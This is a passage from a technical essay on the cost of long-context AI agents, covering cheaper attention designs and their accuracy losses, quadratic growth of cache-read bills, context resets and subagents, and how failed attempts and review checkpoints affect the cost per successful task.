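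Moonshot AI says that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, needs 75% less cache than full attention and produces output up to six times as fast. A 75% reduction is what would result from using full attention in one layer out of four. Kimi K3 uses it in a similar proportion of layers, 24 out of 93. In all these models, doubling a very long context still nearly quadruples the attention computation, but the context has to be several times longer than with full attention before that matters.

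### The theoretical limit

FlashAttention reduces memory traffic without changing the result, but there is probably no similar way to reduce the arithmetic. Duman Keles and colleagues proved quadratic lower bounds for softmax attention in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), and concluded that beating quadratic time while keeping high accuracy may be difficult.

The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which is about how long it takes to determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Trying every combination for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and SETH is the conjecture that no method does substantially better for sufficiently complicated formulas. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but SETH is a stronger claim, and nobody has proved either.

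SETH is linked to attention through the simpler problem of deciding whether two collections of n vectors contain a pair, one from each, whose dot product is zero. If SETH holds, no algorithm can solve this problem in time proportional to n^1.99, or to any other power of n below 2, once the vectors are long enough. Attention also involves two collections of vectors, and it compares every query in one with every key in the other. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) uses this problem and a related one to prove further lower bounds for approximate attention.

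These results don't rule out large savings in practice. They apply to worst-case inputs, and real text may be easier. They also concern only how compute grows with length, so they allow a 32-fold saving from a scan that uses less compute. And they apply only to algorithms that reproduce softmax attention. Duman Keles and colleagues showed that linear time is possible when the score is a polynomial, as linear attention's q·k is. A model with linear attention computes something different, so whether it works as well has to be tested by experiment.

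### What cheaper attention loses

DeepSeek's move to sparse attention is close to a controlled experiment, because V3.2 and V3.1-Terminus have the same architecture apart from the selection step. DeepSeek compared an experimental release of V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus and found no substantial loss on short or long tasks. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, but it had also trained on an extra 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a small loss from sparse attention.

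The damage is easier to see in more extreme designs. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests of V3.2 variants labelled by a fraction, presumably the share of layers that still run their own scan. At 1/4 and 1/8, the changes on three long-context benchmarks were within the margin of error. At 1/32, the score fell by 2.7 points on LongBench but by 29.8 points on the harder LongBench v2, so a developer who tested only on LongBench could have missed most of the damage. Extra training to adapt the model cut the LongBench v2 loss to 5.2 points.

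DeepSeek also tested its V4 models at a million tokens on MRCR, a retrieval test, and on CorpusQA, which it considers closer to real use.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

The V4 models' retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that. It is unclear from the scores how much of the decline comes from compression, because DeepSeek has no V4 model with full attention for comparison.

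The same problem affects V4.1-Flash. Before post-training, it scored slightly higher than V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, but 6.3 points lower on LongBench v2. Its heavier compression could explain the lower score, but so could its smaller size, since V4-Pro has about three times as many parameters. DeepSeek acknowledges that selection errors might still degrade the model in untested cases.

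### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax has tried several attention designs. It released a hybrid linear-attention model in January 2025, then returned to full attention for M2, released that October. M2 uses grouped-query attention in all 62 layers (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*).

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave the company's reasons. According to Sun, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including LongBench, but at a larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the company couldn't tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model,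 or what other weaknesses it had missed.

The savings were also uncertain. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. Sun explained that existing versions spent much of their time moving data, needed higher-precision arithmetic, and didn't yet work well with prefix caching or speculative decoding.

MiniMax also tried converting a model with full attention into a sliding-window hybrid. Performance fell noticeably as the context grew, which Sun called unacceptable for agents. His team found that many of the heads that attend to distant tokens form early in pre-training, and that later training hardly changes them. This may explain why DeepSeek's conversion went better. Its indexer was trained to imitate the existing heads and could still select tokens from anywhere in the context, whereas a sliding window prevents those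 heads from reaching most of the context.

Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on cheaper attention, but some readers took the post as a general verdict against it. tscholak, a researcher working on hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had said no such thing.

In 2026, MiniMax adopted sparse selection for M3. Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model with sparse selection from scratch on 3 trillion tokens and found that it performed on par with a model using grouped-query attention. M3 still computes softmax attention over exact keys and values, so unlike linear attention it can recover the details of any token it selects. But the result may not hold at larger scale. MiniMax trained M2 on nearly ten times as much text as Lai and colleagues used, and the company's earlier hybrid matched full attention only until it was scaled up.

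## Why an agent's bill grows faster than its number of steps

An agent resends its growing history with every call, and the customer pays for that history each time, so the total cost grows quadratically with the number of steps. This would be true even if attention took no compute. Caching lowers the price, but the growth is still quadratic.

Suppose an agent starts with a context of c tokens and each call adds d tokens, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. The first call stores the opening context in the cache. The second call reads c tokens from the cache, the third reads c + d, and the fourth reads c + 2d. Over k calls this adds up to

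cache reads = (k − 1)c + d(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

The first term is the opening context, which the agent rereads on every call after the first. This term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second term is the history the agent has built up since then, and it grows with the square of the number of calls.

### The bill for 20 calls and for 100

The blogger Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, applies current prices to a hypothetical session. The agent starts with 60,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, and a tool returns another 5,000, so d is 5,500. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $6.25 per million tokens for cache writes, $0.50 for cache reads and $25 for output, which gives this bill:

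| Charge | 20 calls | 100 calls | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $1.04 | $16.31 | 15.7-fold |
| Cache writes | $1.03 | $3.78 | 3.7-fold |
| Output | $0.25 | $1.25 | 5-fold |
| Total | $2.32 | $21.34 | 9.2-fold |

Making five times as many calls costs 9.2 times as much. If the number of calls is proportional to task length, the cost exponent b over this range is log 9.2 / log 5, or 1.38. The second call costs about 8 cents and the 100th about 35 cents, although the agent does the same amount of new work in each.

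Without caching, the customer would pay the full input price of $5 per million tokens for the whole history in every call. The 100 calls would cost about $167 and the 20 calls about $11.50. Caching therefore cuts the bill for the 100 calls to an eighth.

Alderson assumes that the cache never expires, which he considers reasonable for agents that work without waiting for a person. But if the agent waited more than five minutes before its 100th call, the provider would process and store all 604,500 tokens again, and that call would cost $3.44 more. Paying for the one-hour cache from the start would add $2.27 to the whole session.

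### Tokens times calls

exe.dev, a company that makes a coding agent called Shelley, found the same pattern in its own bills. exe.dev broke down the cost of an ordinary conversation in which an agent added a feature to a program. Cache reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% of the final bill of $12.93.

exe.dev also drew a random sample of 250 conversations and plotted each one's cumulative cost against its context length. The curves differ a lot because some agents wrote more code and spent more on output, others read large parts of a codebase and spent more on cache writes, and some lost the cache while they waited for the user. The 87% share for cache reads comes from only one conversation, and exe.dev did not publish an average for the sample.

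Among conversations that had at least 20 calls and reached 100,000 tokens, the number of calls made a large difference to cost. exe.dev points out that the cost of cache reads grows with the number of tokens times the number of calls, though people often describe it as growing with the square of the context length. Two conversations of the same length can have very different numbers of calls.

In exe.dev's data, the median input was about 285 tokens and the median output about 100. An agent that started with an empty context and added 385 tokens per call would need 260 calls to reach 100,000 tokens, and its cache reads would cost about $6.40 at Opus 5 prices. With Alderson's 5,500 tokens per call, it would need 18 calls, and the reads would cost about 37 cents. Real conversations mix small and large steps, so most of them probably fall between these two cases.

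The cost exponent for long tasks therefore depends on whether agents take more steps or larger ones. If a task twice as long takes twice as many steps of the same size, cache reads eventually quadruple. They grow more slowly if agents take larger steps on longer tasks.

Developers can lower the bill by making each step larger, so that the agent takes fewer of them. Some coding agents refuse to return a large file in one piece, which exe.dev considers a mistake because the model will read the whole file anyway. Suppose the context is 100,000 tokens long and the file is 10,000. Reading the file in five calls instead of one adds about 20 cents in cache reads on Opus 5, more than three times the cost of writing the file to the cache.

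Alderson calculates that 10% fewer calls would cut the cost of the 100-call session by about 16%. That holds if the agent also reads and writes 10% less text. If it handles the same text in 90 larger calls, the saving is about 8%.

An agent that makes fewer calls also gets less feedback. exe.dev compares an agent that works through a long task without checking its results to a navigator using dead reckoning. Such an agent costs less to run but may be heading in the wrong direction.

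### How prices differ between models

How fast the bill grows also depends on the price of cache reads relative to other tokens, and on whether the provider charges more for long contexts. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets cache reads at between 2.5% and 10% of the input price, with the lowest rate on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The company's recent models, except Haiku 5.5, cost the same per token at any context length up to a million tokens. Anthropic used to charge a premium on every token of a request with more than 200,000 input tokens, even if most of them came from the cache.

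OpenAI still doubles its input price above 272,000 tokens. Output also costs 1.5 times as much, and both increases apply to the full request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same doubling for cached input, from $0.40 to $0.80 per million tokens. In Alderson's session, the context passes the threshold at the 40th call, and the price of a call rises from 14 to 29 cents. The surcharge raises the bill for 100 calls from $17.07 to $29.64.

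The next table shows what Alderson's session would cost at each model's prices if all the models used the same number of tokens. In practice, the number will differ between models.

| Model | 20 calls | 100 calls | Increase | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.08 | $18.21 | 5.9-fold | 1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.46 | $14.57 | 5.9-fold | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.44 | $10.55 | 7.3-fold | 1.24 |
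| Claude Opus 5 | $2.32 | $21.34 | 9.2-fold | 1.38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $4.64 | $42.68 | 9.2-fold | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.85 | $29.64 | 16-fold | 1.72 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is cheaper than Opus 5 for 20 calls and about 40% more expensive for 100. Alderson found the same reversal, but his figure for 100 calls was $36.20. He used the launch prices of $5 for input and $30 for output, which Willison quotes, and left out the charge for cache writes. OpenAI guarantees the current promotional prices only until November 21, 2026. It also charges higher rates for long contexts on its GPT-6 models.

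Some customers avoid the surcharge. OpenAI doesn't apply its long-context charges to people who use Codex, its coding agent, and sign in with ChatGPT.

One of Anthropic's price cuts also gives some indication of how much real customers spend on cache reads. In September 2026, the company released Fable 5.1 with cache reads 75% cheaper than on Fable 5 and the base price unchanged (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would cut typical bills by about 25%, and bills for complex coding and other agent work by up to about 45% (iClarified, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

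A 75% cut in the cost of cache reads saves 25% of the bill if cache reads made up a third of it, and 45% if they made up 60%. In Alderson's session, cache reads reach a third of the bill after about 11 calls, 60% after about 40, and 76% at 100. Anthropic's customers therefore seem to spend a smaller share of their bills on old history than an unbroken session of 100 calls would suggest, perhaps because they already keep sessions short.

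### What a cache read costs the provider

Alderson thinks providers make an enormous profit on cache reads. Over the 100 calls on Opus 5, the agent rereads an average of 330,000 tokens per call. If each call takes two minutes and each token takes up 30 kilobytes, the provider stores about 10 gigabytes for 3.3 hours and receives $16.31. That is about 50 cents per gigabyte-hour, while Amazon rents out ordinary computer memory for well under one cent. He acknowledges that this comparison ignores the expensive networking needed to bring each cache to the right chips at the right time.

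OpenAI's prices also suggest that storing text between calls costs much less than reading it. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* reports that storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. On GPT-6 Astra, the extra 11.5 hours cost $12.50 per million tokens. At that rate, storing 100,000 tokens for the two minutes between calls costs about 0.4 cents, while reading them once from the cache costs 10 cents.

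A long history adds computing costs as well as storage costs. The chips must compare every new token with the history and fetch the history from memory for every token they generate. The output price doesn't rise with context length to cover this work, so part of the charge for cache reads pays for it.

The dimensions of Kimi K2.6, the open model from the earlier calculations, give a rough estimate of how long the chips spend processing the history in an average call of Alderson's long session. The chips write 500 tokens and read a cache of about 11.5 gigabytes for each token. On a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, all 500 reads take 10 milliseconds in total. Comparing the 5,000 new input tokens with the history takes about another 10 milliseconds. Epoch AI found that calculations of this kind overstate real performance five-fold on average, so 0.1 seconds is a better estimate than 20 milliseconds.

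Assuming a chip costs $5 an hour to run, the attention work for that call costs about 1 cent. Storing the cache in ordinary memory at one cent per gigabyte-hour adds 0.4 cents. The customer pays 16.5 cents for the cache reads, about 12 times the total of those two costs.

Opus 5 might need more memory per token than K2.6. Even at 125 kilobytes per token, as in grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads, the provider's cost would be under 4 cents. Alderson is therefore probably right that the price is well above the cost, but the gap is much smaller than his comparison with rented memory implies.

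Anthropic's prices support this. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens for cache reads on Opus 5 but $0.25 on Fable 5.1, which is a larger model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* listed cache reads on Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $0.20. Anthropic now charges $0.10, and the input and output prices haven't changed. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to serve Sonnet 5.5, but it is at least as likely that it accepted a lower profit margin.

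DeepSeek charges far less for cache reads. In Alderson's figures for DeepSeek V4-Flash, a cache read costs about 2% as much as fresh input, and 100 calls cost six times as much as 20. He notes that other providers of the same model charge ten times as much as DeepSeek for cache reads.

The customer's bill also grows differently from the provider's costs. The customer pays for cache reads on every call, but the amount of attention work depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes, however the agent divides them into calls. If an agent handles the same text in ten times as many calls, the customer pays roughly ten times as much for cache reads. The chips do about the same amount of attention arithmetic, although the provider has to find and load the cache more often. Part of the quadratic growth in the bill therefore comes from how providers have chosen to charge, which they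 could change without changing their models.

### How fresh starts limit the growth

Opus 5 can take into account at most a million tokens at once, a limit called its context window. Alderson's agent would reach that limit after 171 calls. To continue, it would need a context reset, which replaces the history with a summary or clears it. An agent can also reset much earlier to save money.

Opening a new session has a price, h, which is at least the cost of writing the opening context to the cache. After that, the accumulated history costs roughly p·d·k²/2 to reread, where p is the price of a cache read per token. Spread over the k calls of the session, these two costs come to

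cost per call = h/k + p·d·k/2

Short sessions waste money on opening costs, and long ones on rereading. (Rereading the opening context and adding new text cost about the same per call in either case, so the formula leaves them out.) The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

k = √(2h/(p·d))

On Opus 5, writing 60,000 tokens costs $0.375, and p·d is $0.00275. The cheapest session therefore has about 17 calls. The exact number matters little, as this breakdown of 100 calls shows:

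| Sessions | Calls in each | Total cost | Longest context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | $14.20 | 82,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $11.80 | 109,500 |
| 5 | 20 | $11.60 | 164,500 |
| 2 | 50 | $14.80 | 329,500 |
| 1 | 100 | $21.30 | 604,500 |

Splitting 100 calls into five sessions of 20 costs just over half as much as running them in one session, if nothing is lost between sessions. Cheaper cache reads make longer sessions worthwhile. The best session length is about 23 calls on Opus 5.5 and 33 on Fable 5.2.

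Regular context resets stop the quadratic growth. If every session has 20 calls and starts with the same amount of text, 1,000 calls cost ten times as much as 100, so the cost exponent is 1. This works only if the agent can start the 50th session with no more information than it had at the start of the second.

A complex task may require each session to use notes from earlier ones. Suppose each session leaves 2,000 tokens of notes, and every later session has to load all of them. The notes add only about 30 cents to the cost of the first 100 calls, but over 1,000 calls they add about $39 to a bill of $116. Between 100 and 1,000 calls, the total cost then grows with an exponent of 1.11, so the cost per call still rises, but much more slowly than in a single session.

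Deleting old material from the middle of a history usually saves less than a reset. The cache works only up to the first changed token, so the provider must reprocess everything after it. Suppose an agent with a 300,000-token context removes a 50,000-token test log that comes directly after the opening context. The provider must then rewrite the 190,000 tokens after the log to the cache, which costs an extra $1.09 on Opus 5. The shorter context saves 2.5 cents per call, so the deletion pays off only after 44 more calls. On Fable 5.1, editing earlier parts of a conversation also invalidates the model's stored reasoning, as LiteLLM warns developers.

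### Subagents and notes

An agent can also keep material out of its main context from the start by giving part of the task to a subagent, a separate model session that has its own context and returns only its result. Shelley's keyword search tool works similarly. It calls a model to search the code, so irrelevant results never enter the main conversation.

Suppose an agent on Opus 5 has a context of 300,000 tokens and needs ten calls, each adding 5,500 tokens, to find the cause of a bug. In the main conversation, these calls cost $2.09, and the 55,000 tokens they add cost nearly 3 cents in every later call. A subagent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions can make the same ten calls for 64 cents. Handing over the work adds about 15 cents, because the main agent has to reread its own history in that call, but the main conversation then grows by only a short answer.

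This saving depends on the subagent needing much less background than the main agent has. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in Anthropic's tests the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. If a thousand subagents each needed a different opening context of 60,000 tokens, writing those contexts to the cache would cost $600 at Fable 5.2's prices before any subagent did any work. If they all started with the same text and shared one cache, the total would be about $13.

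Parallel subagents can also duplicate each other's work. Two of them may read the same files, or solve the same problem in ways that don't fit together, and the main agent then has to make more calls to combine the results. A multi-agent system can therefore use more tokens than a single agent, even though each agent's context is shorter. Its advantage may then be speed or a better result rather than a lower bill.

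A simpler method is to keep notes in files. The agent writes down what it has learned, such as the cause of a failed test, and reopens the file only when needed, so the notes take up no context in the meantime. As exe.dev observes, programmers already rely on something similar. They often start a new conversation for a new task, and the code in the repository contains what the agent needs from the earlier work.

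Models differ in how well they use such notes. Samaa TV reports that when Anthropic tested this with the card game Slay the Spire, notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This is a developer's claim about a single game and may not carry over to programming, but it suggests that a method that fails with one model may work with its successor.

Recursive language models, which exe.dev mentions as a possible next step, combine these ideas. A program stores the long text outside the model's context. The model writes code to search it and calls itself or another model on the parts that seem relevant. No single call has to include the whole text, but the number of calls can grow, and a poor search can miss the passage that matters.

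### What a fresh start loses

exe.dev argues that the tokens an agent spends on catching up after a restart are very likely cheaper than those it would spend on continuing, and that the result will often be the same. It gives no measurements of either. The first part is easy to check for Alderson's session.

Writing the summary is cheap. At the end of a 20-call session on Opus 5, one more call to write a 2,000-token summary costs about 17 cents, most of it for reading the existing history. Writing four such summaries and loading each one into the next session raises the price of the five sessions from $11.60 to about $12.40.

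Repeated work can cost more. If a summary mentions that a test failed but leaves out that the agent already tried the obvious fix, the next session might try it again. The single long session costs $21.34, so each of the four restarts could waste another $2.24 before the five sessions cost as much. That would pay for about 19 calls, nearly a whole session. For the token bill alone, following exe.dev's advice still saves money even if the summaries leave out a lot.

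Leaving a detail out of the summary can also make the agent fail. Suppose the agent in a database project learns early on that one table contains duplicate records, but the summary doesn't mention it. Every later session may then assume the records are unique, and the final result will be wrong.

Keeping the full history doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, though. DeepSeek's V4 models became worse at retrieval beyond 128,000 tokens, and even Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in DeepSeek's comparison, scored only 71.7 on CorpusQA at a million tokens. These tests show that a model can have the relevant text in its context and still give a wrong answer, although they don't involve an agent reading its own history.

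Alderson's single session ends with more than 600,000 tokens in its context, whereas sessions of 20 calls stay below 170,000. A reset could therefore help or harm accuracy, because it removes failed attempts and old test results that could mislead the agent, but also details that it may need later. The balance probably depends on the task. An agent fixing a hundred unrelated faults loses little with each reset, while one tracing a single fault through a large system may need details from its first calls.

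Five sessions with summaries can fail more often than the long session and still cost less per success. If the long session succeeds 80% of the time, its expected cost per success is $26.68. The five sessions cost $12.40 per attempt, so they would be cheaper per success if they succeeded more than about 46% of the time.

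## How failed attempts raise the cost of a success on long tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so a customer must pay for more attempts to get one correct result. Even if the cost of an attempt per human-hour stays the same, the cost of a success per human-hour rises with task length. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the success rate falls with length and how early someone notices a failure.

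### Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct answer as

expected cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance of success

For a problem that the agent can never solve, the cost is infinite.

By this measure, a model with higher token prices can be the cheaper one. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, Erol and colleagues put the cost of a correct answer at $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini charges less per token. (Both figures use the price of a human expert for any problem where the expert is cheaper.)

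The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. It also assumes that the customer can recognise a correct answer, since paying for several answers is little use otherwise. A customer who can't may run the model several times and take the most common answer (majority voting). Erol and colleagues found that the small gains in accuracy from this rarely justified the extra cost.

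### The half-life model

Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposes a simple rule for how success falls with task length. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length L and an agent with a 50% time horizon of H, the chance of success is

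p(L) = 2^(−L/H)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with H as the half-life. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps that must all succeed.

Suppose an agent costs $10 per human-hour and has a time horizon of two hours.

| Task length | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success | Cost per success, per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
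| 1 hour | $10 | 71% | $14 | $14 |
| 2 hours | $20 | 50% | $40 | $20 |
| 4 hours | $40 | 25% | $160 | $40 |
| 8 hours | $80 | 6% | $1,280 | $160 |

A person who charges $100 an hour would do the eight-hour task for $800. Each doubling of task length raises these costs by a larger factor than the previous doubling did, so no single cost exponent describes them.

Ord compared the constant-failure-rate model with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Across all the AI models METR tested, his curve seemed to fit about as well as METR's own. But the two curves predict very different costs for tasks longer than the time horizon.

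### The cost under METR's curve

Under METR's logistic curve, the average number of attempts per success is

1 + (L/H)^β

The number of attempts per success grows as a power of task length, which is much slower than exponential growth. For the eight-hour task with a slope β of 1, a success takes five attempts and costs $400.

| Task length | Half-life model | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
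|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $14 | $15 | $17 |
| 2 hours | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 4 hours | $160 | $120 | $101 |
| 8 hours | $1,280 | $400 | $264 |
| 16 hours | $40,960 | $1,440 | $717 |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's data. For the ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes in the current test set, β ranges from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro.

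For tasks that take hours, the true slope is probably nearer the top of that range or above it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The new horizons imply a slope of at least 0.9. METR expects errors in the task lengths to lower the 80% horizons and raise the longest 50% horizons, which would also make the slope look too shallow.

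METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of task length also understates how quickly success falls on longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the line with a flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes, then get more difficult at a fairly steady rate. A single slope averages the flat stretch with the steeper one, so it is too shallow for longer tasks.

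Failed attempts raise the cost exponent b more as tasks get longer relative to the agent's horizon. If attempts cost the same per human-hour at every length and β is 1, the exponent for the cost per success is 1.2 at a quarter of the horizon, 1.5 at the horizon and 1.8 at four times the horizon. If the cost per attempt rises faster than task length, failures add the same amount to a higher starting exponent. Opus 5.5's bill for Alderson's session grew with an exponent of 1.24 between 20 and 100 calls. At the horizon, failures would add 0.5, making the exponent for the cost per success about 1.74.

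A model with a longer horizon has a lower cost per success on any given task. With a horizon of 12 hours instead of two, the eight-hour task would cost $133 per success. But if one compares each year's best model on tasks at its own 50% horizon, failures double the cost for each model, so they don't change the trend in unit cost.

### Whether agents recover from errors

Ord noticed that human success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded at about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the data may combine people of different ability, with the strongest accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

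Gus Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

p(L) = 2^(−(L/H)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. k was below 1 for every model, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepts that the failure rate probably isn't constant. With k = 0.6, the eight-hour task costs $393, almost the same as under METR's curve with a slope of 1.

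Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The choice between them matters more on longer tasks. The forum post *On economics of a s i agents* considers an agent that costs $17.60 per human-hour and has a five-hour horizon. A 40-hour task would cost about $180,000 per success with a constant failure rate and $13,700 with a Weibull curve with k = 0.7. With METR's curve and a slope of 1, it would cost about $6,300, close to the $6,000 that the post assumes for a person.

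METR's curves can't show whether agents recover from errors. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher on some tasks than on others. Successes on long tasks will mostly come from the tasks with lower rates, so the average failure rate will appear to fall with length. Zhao proves that any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less could arise this way, and that the same curve could also come from failure rates that rise within each task.

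If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. Zhao found that the two successes were more likely, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the ten leading models. An extra hour within a task therefore seems to reduce the chance of success more than a separate one-hour attempt does. This might be because errors accumulate or because longer tasks are harder per hour.

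This evidence is weaker than the nine-out-of-ten result suggests. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured human times, the difference was not significant for any model. The method also assumes that attempts on the same task are independent, which can't be confirmed from the data. But Zhao found no significant evidence in any of the main tests that failure rates fall during a task.

It's also unclear whether newer agents recover better from errors. Hamilton saw no relationship between k and model capability. This suggests that better models make fewer errors throughout a task without getting better at recovering from them, though he warns against reading much into so little data. In Zhao's fits, the slope falls from 0.79 for GPT-5 to 0.61 for Opus 4.6, but METR's experiment suggests that much of Opus 4.6's shallow slope comes from failures on short tasks rather than better performance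 on long ones.

### Retrying the same task

Real retries aren't fully independent. Suppose a customer has 120 two-hour tasks, of which the agent always solves 40, never solves 40 and sometimes solves 40. GPT-5's tasks near its time horizon split into roughly equal thirds in the same way. Each attempt costs $20, and the agent succeeds half the time on the last group.

| Round | Tasks attempted | Successes | Cost per success in this round |
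|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 60 | $40 |
| Second | 60 | 10 | $120 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | $200 |

The formula gives the right answer for the first round, when the customer tries each task once. Later rounds cost more because impossible tasks make up a growing share of those left. By the third round, a success costs as much as paying a person $100 an hour to do the task. A sensible customer would stop there, with 45 tasks still unsolved.

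### Catching failures early

The half-life figures assume that the agent works to the end of every failed attempt. If it noticed a fatal error at once and started again, the average amount of work per success would be

(H / ln 2) × (2^(L/H) − 1)

If each attempt stops as soon as it fails, a success on the eight-hour task takes 43.3 human-hours on average and costs $433, compared with $1,280 if every attempt runs the full eight hours. There are 15 failed attempts on average, each lasting about 2.4 hours. The cost still grows exponentially with task length, because all of a failed attempt's work is lost and the next attempt starts from the beginning.

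Checkpoints prevent this. If the agent saves its work after each hour and someone checks it, a failure wastes only the latest hour of work. Each hour costs about $14 per success, so the whole task costs $113 plus the price of the checks. A 16-hour task would cost twice as much, and the cost exponent would be 1 again.

Each check costs something, so adding checkpoints does not always lower the total cost. The next table shows the total for the eight-hour task under the half-life model, assuming a check costs the same whatever the size of the piece.

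| Pieces | Free checks | $5 per check | $20 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,280 | $1,360 | $1,600 |
| 2 | $320 | $360 | $480 |
| 4 | $160 | $200 | $320 |
| 8 | $113 | $170 | $339 |
| 16 | $95 | $190 | $476 |

At $100 an hour, $20 pays for 12 minutes of a person's time.

*On economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because if the failure rate is highest at the start, every new agent has to go through that risky period again. This is a good objection if every piece has to succeed on the first try. With k = 0.6, eight one-hour pieces would all succeed only 2.6% of the time, compared with 20% for one continuous attempt. But if the customer can check and repeat each piece separately, the eight pieces cost $126 plus the cost of checking, while repeating the whole task until it succeeds costs $393.

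### What a check costs

Human review can easily cost more than the agent. The same forum post assumes that reviewing an attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, at $150 an hour. This adds $30 per human-hour to the agent's $17.60, and the customer pays it for failed attempts too. Even if the agent were free, a 40-hour task with k = 0.7 would cost more than hiring a person unless the agent's horizon was longer than 12 hours. This result depends heavily on the assumed review time.

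In the eight-hour example, an equally thorough review at $100 an hour would add $160 to each $80 attempt. Under METR's curve with a slope of 1, this would raise the cost of a success from $400 to $1,200, which is more than the $800 cost of having a person do the task.

If a check misses some errors, the results it accepts are also less reliable on longer tasks. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones. About 5% of accepted results are wrong on the one-hour task, where the success rate is 67%. That rises to 29% on the eight-hour task, where the success rate is 20%, because there are many more failures for each success.

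Some work is cheap to check automatically. An agent converting a large program to a new language can run the tests after each file, and a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. Another example in the post is trading strategies, which a customer can test on past market data. But code that passes its tests may still need a person to make it usable, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

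Checkpoints can work even when each stage of a project depends on the last, because each stage can still have its own test. They work poorly when an early mistake, such as a bad database design or the wrong research question, shows up only at the end. To catch such a mistake in the first hour, a reviewer would have to understand most of the project.

For this kind of task, the customer can limit the loss by letting the agent try once and hiring a person if it fails. If an attempt costs $80 and a person costs $800, this saves money when the agent's chance of success is above 10%. If reviewing the attempt costs another $160, the chance has to be above 30%.

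## How serving many users at once lowers the cost

Providers run many requests on the same chips at once, and the number of requests is the batch size. Larger batches lower the cost of each token because the chips read the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. This saving is very large for short contexts and much smaller for long ones.

### Sharing the weights

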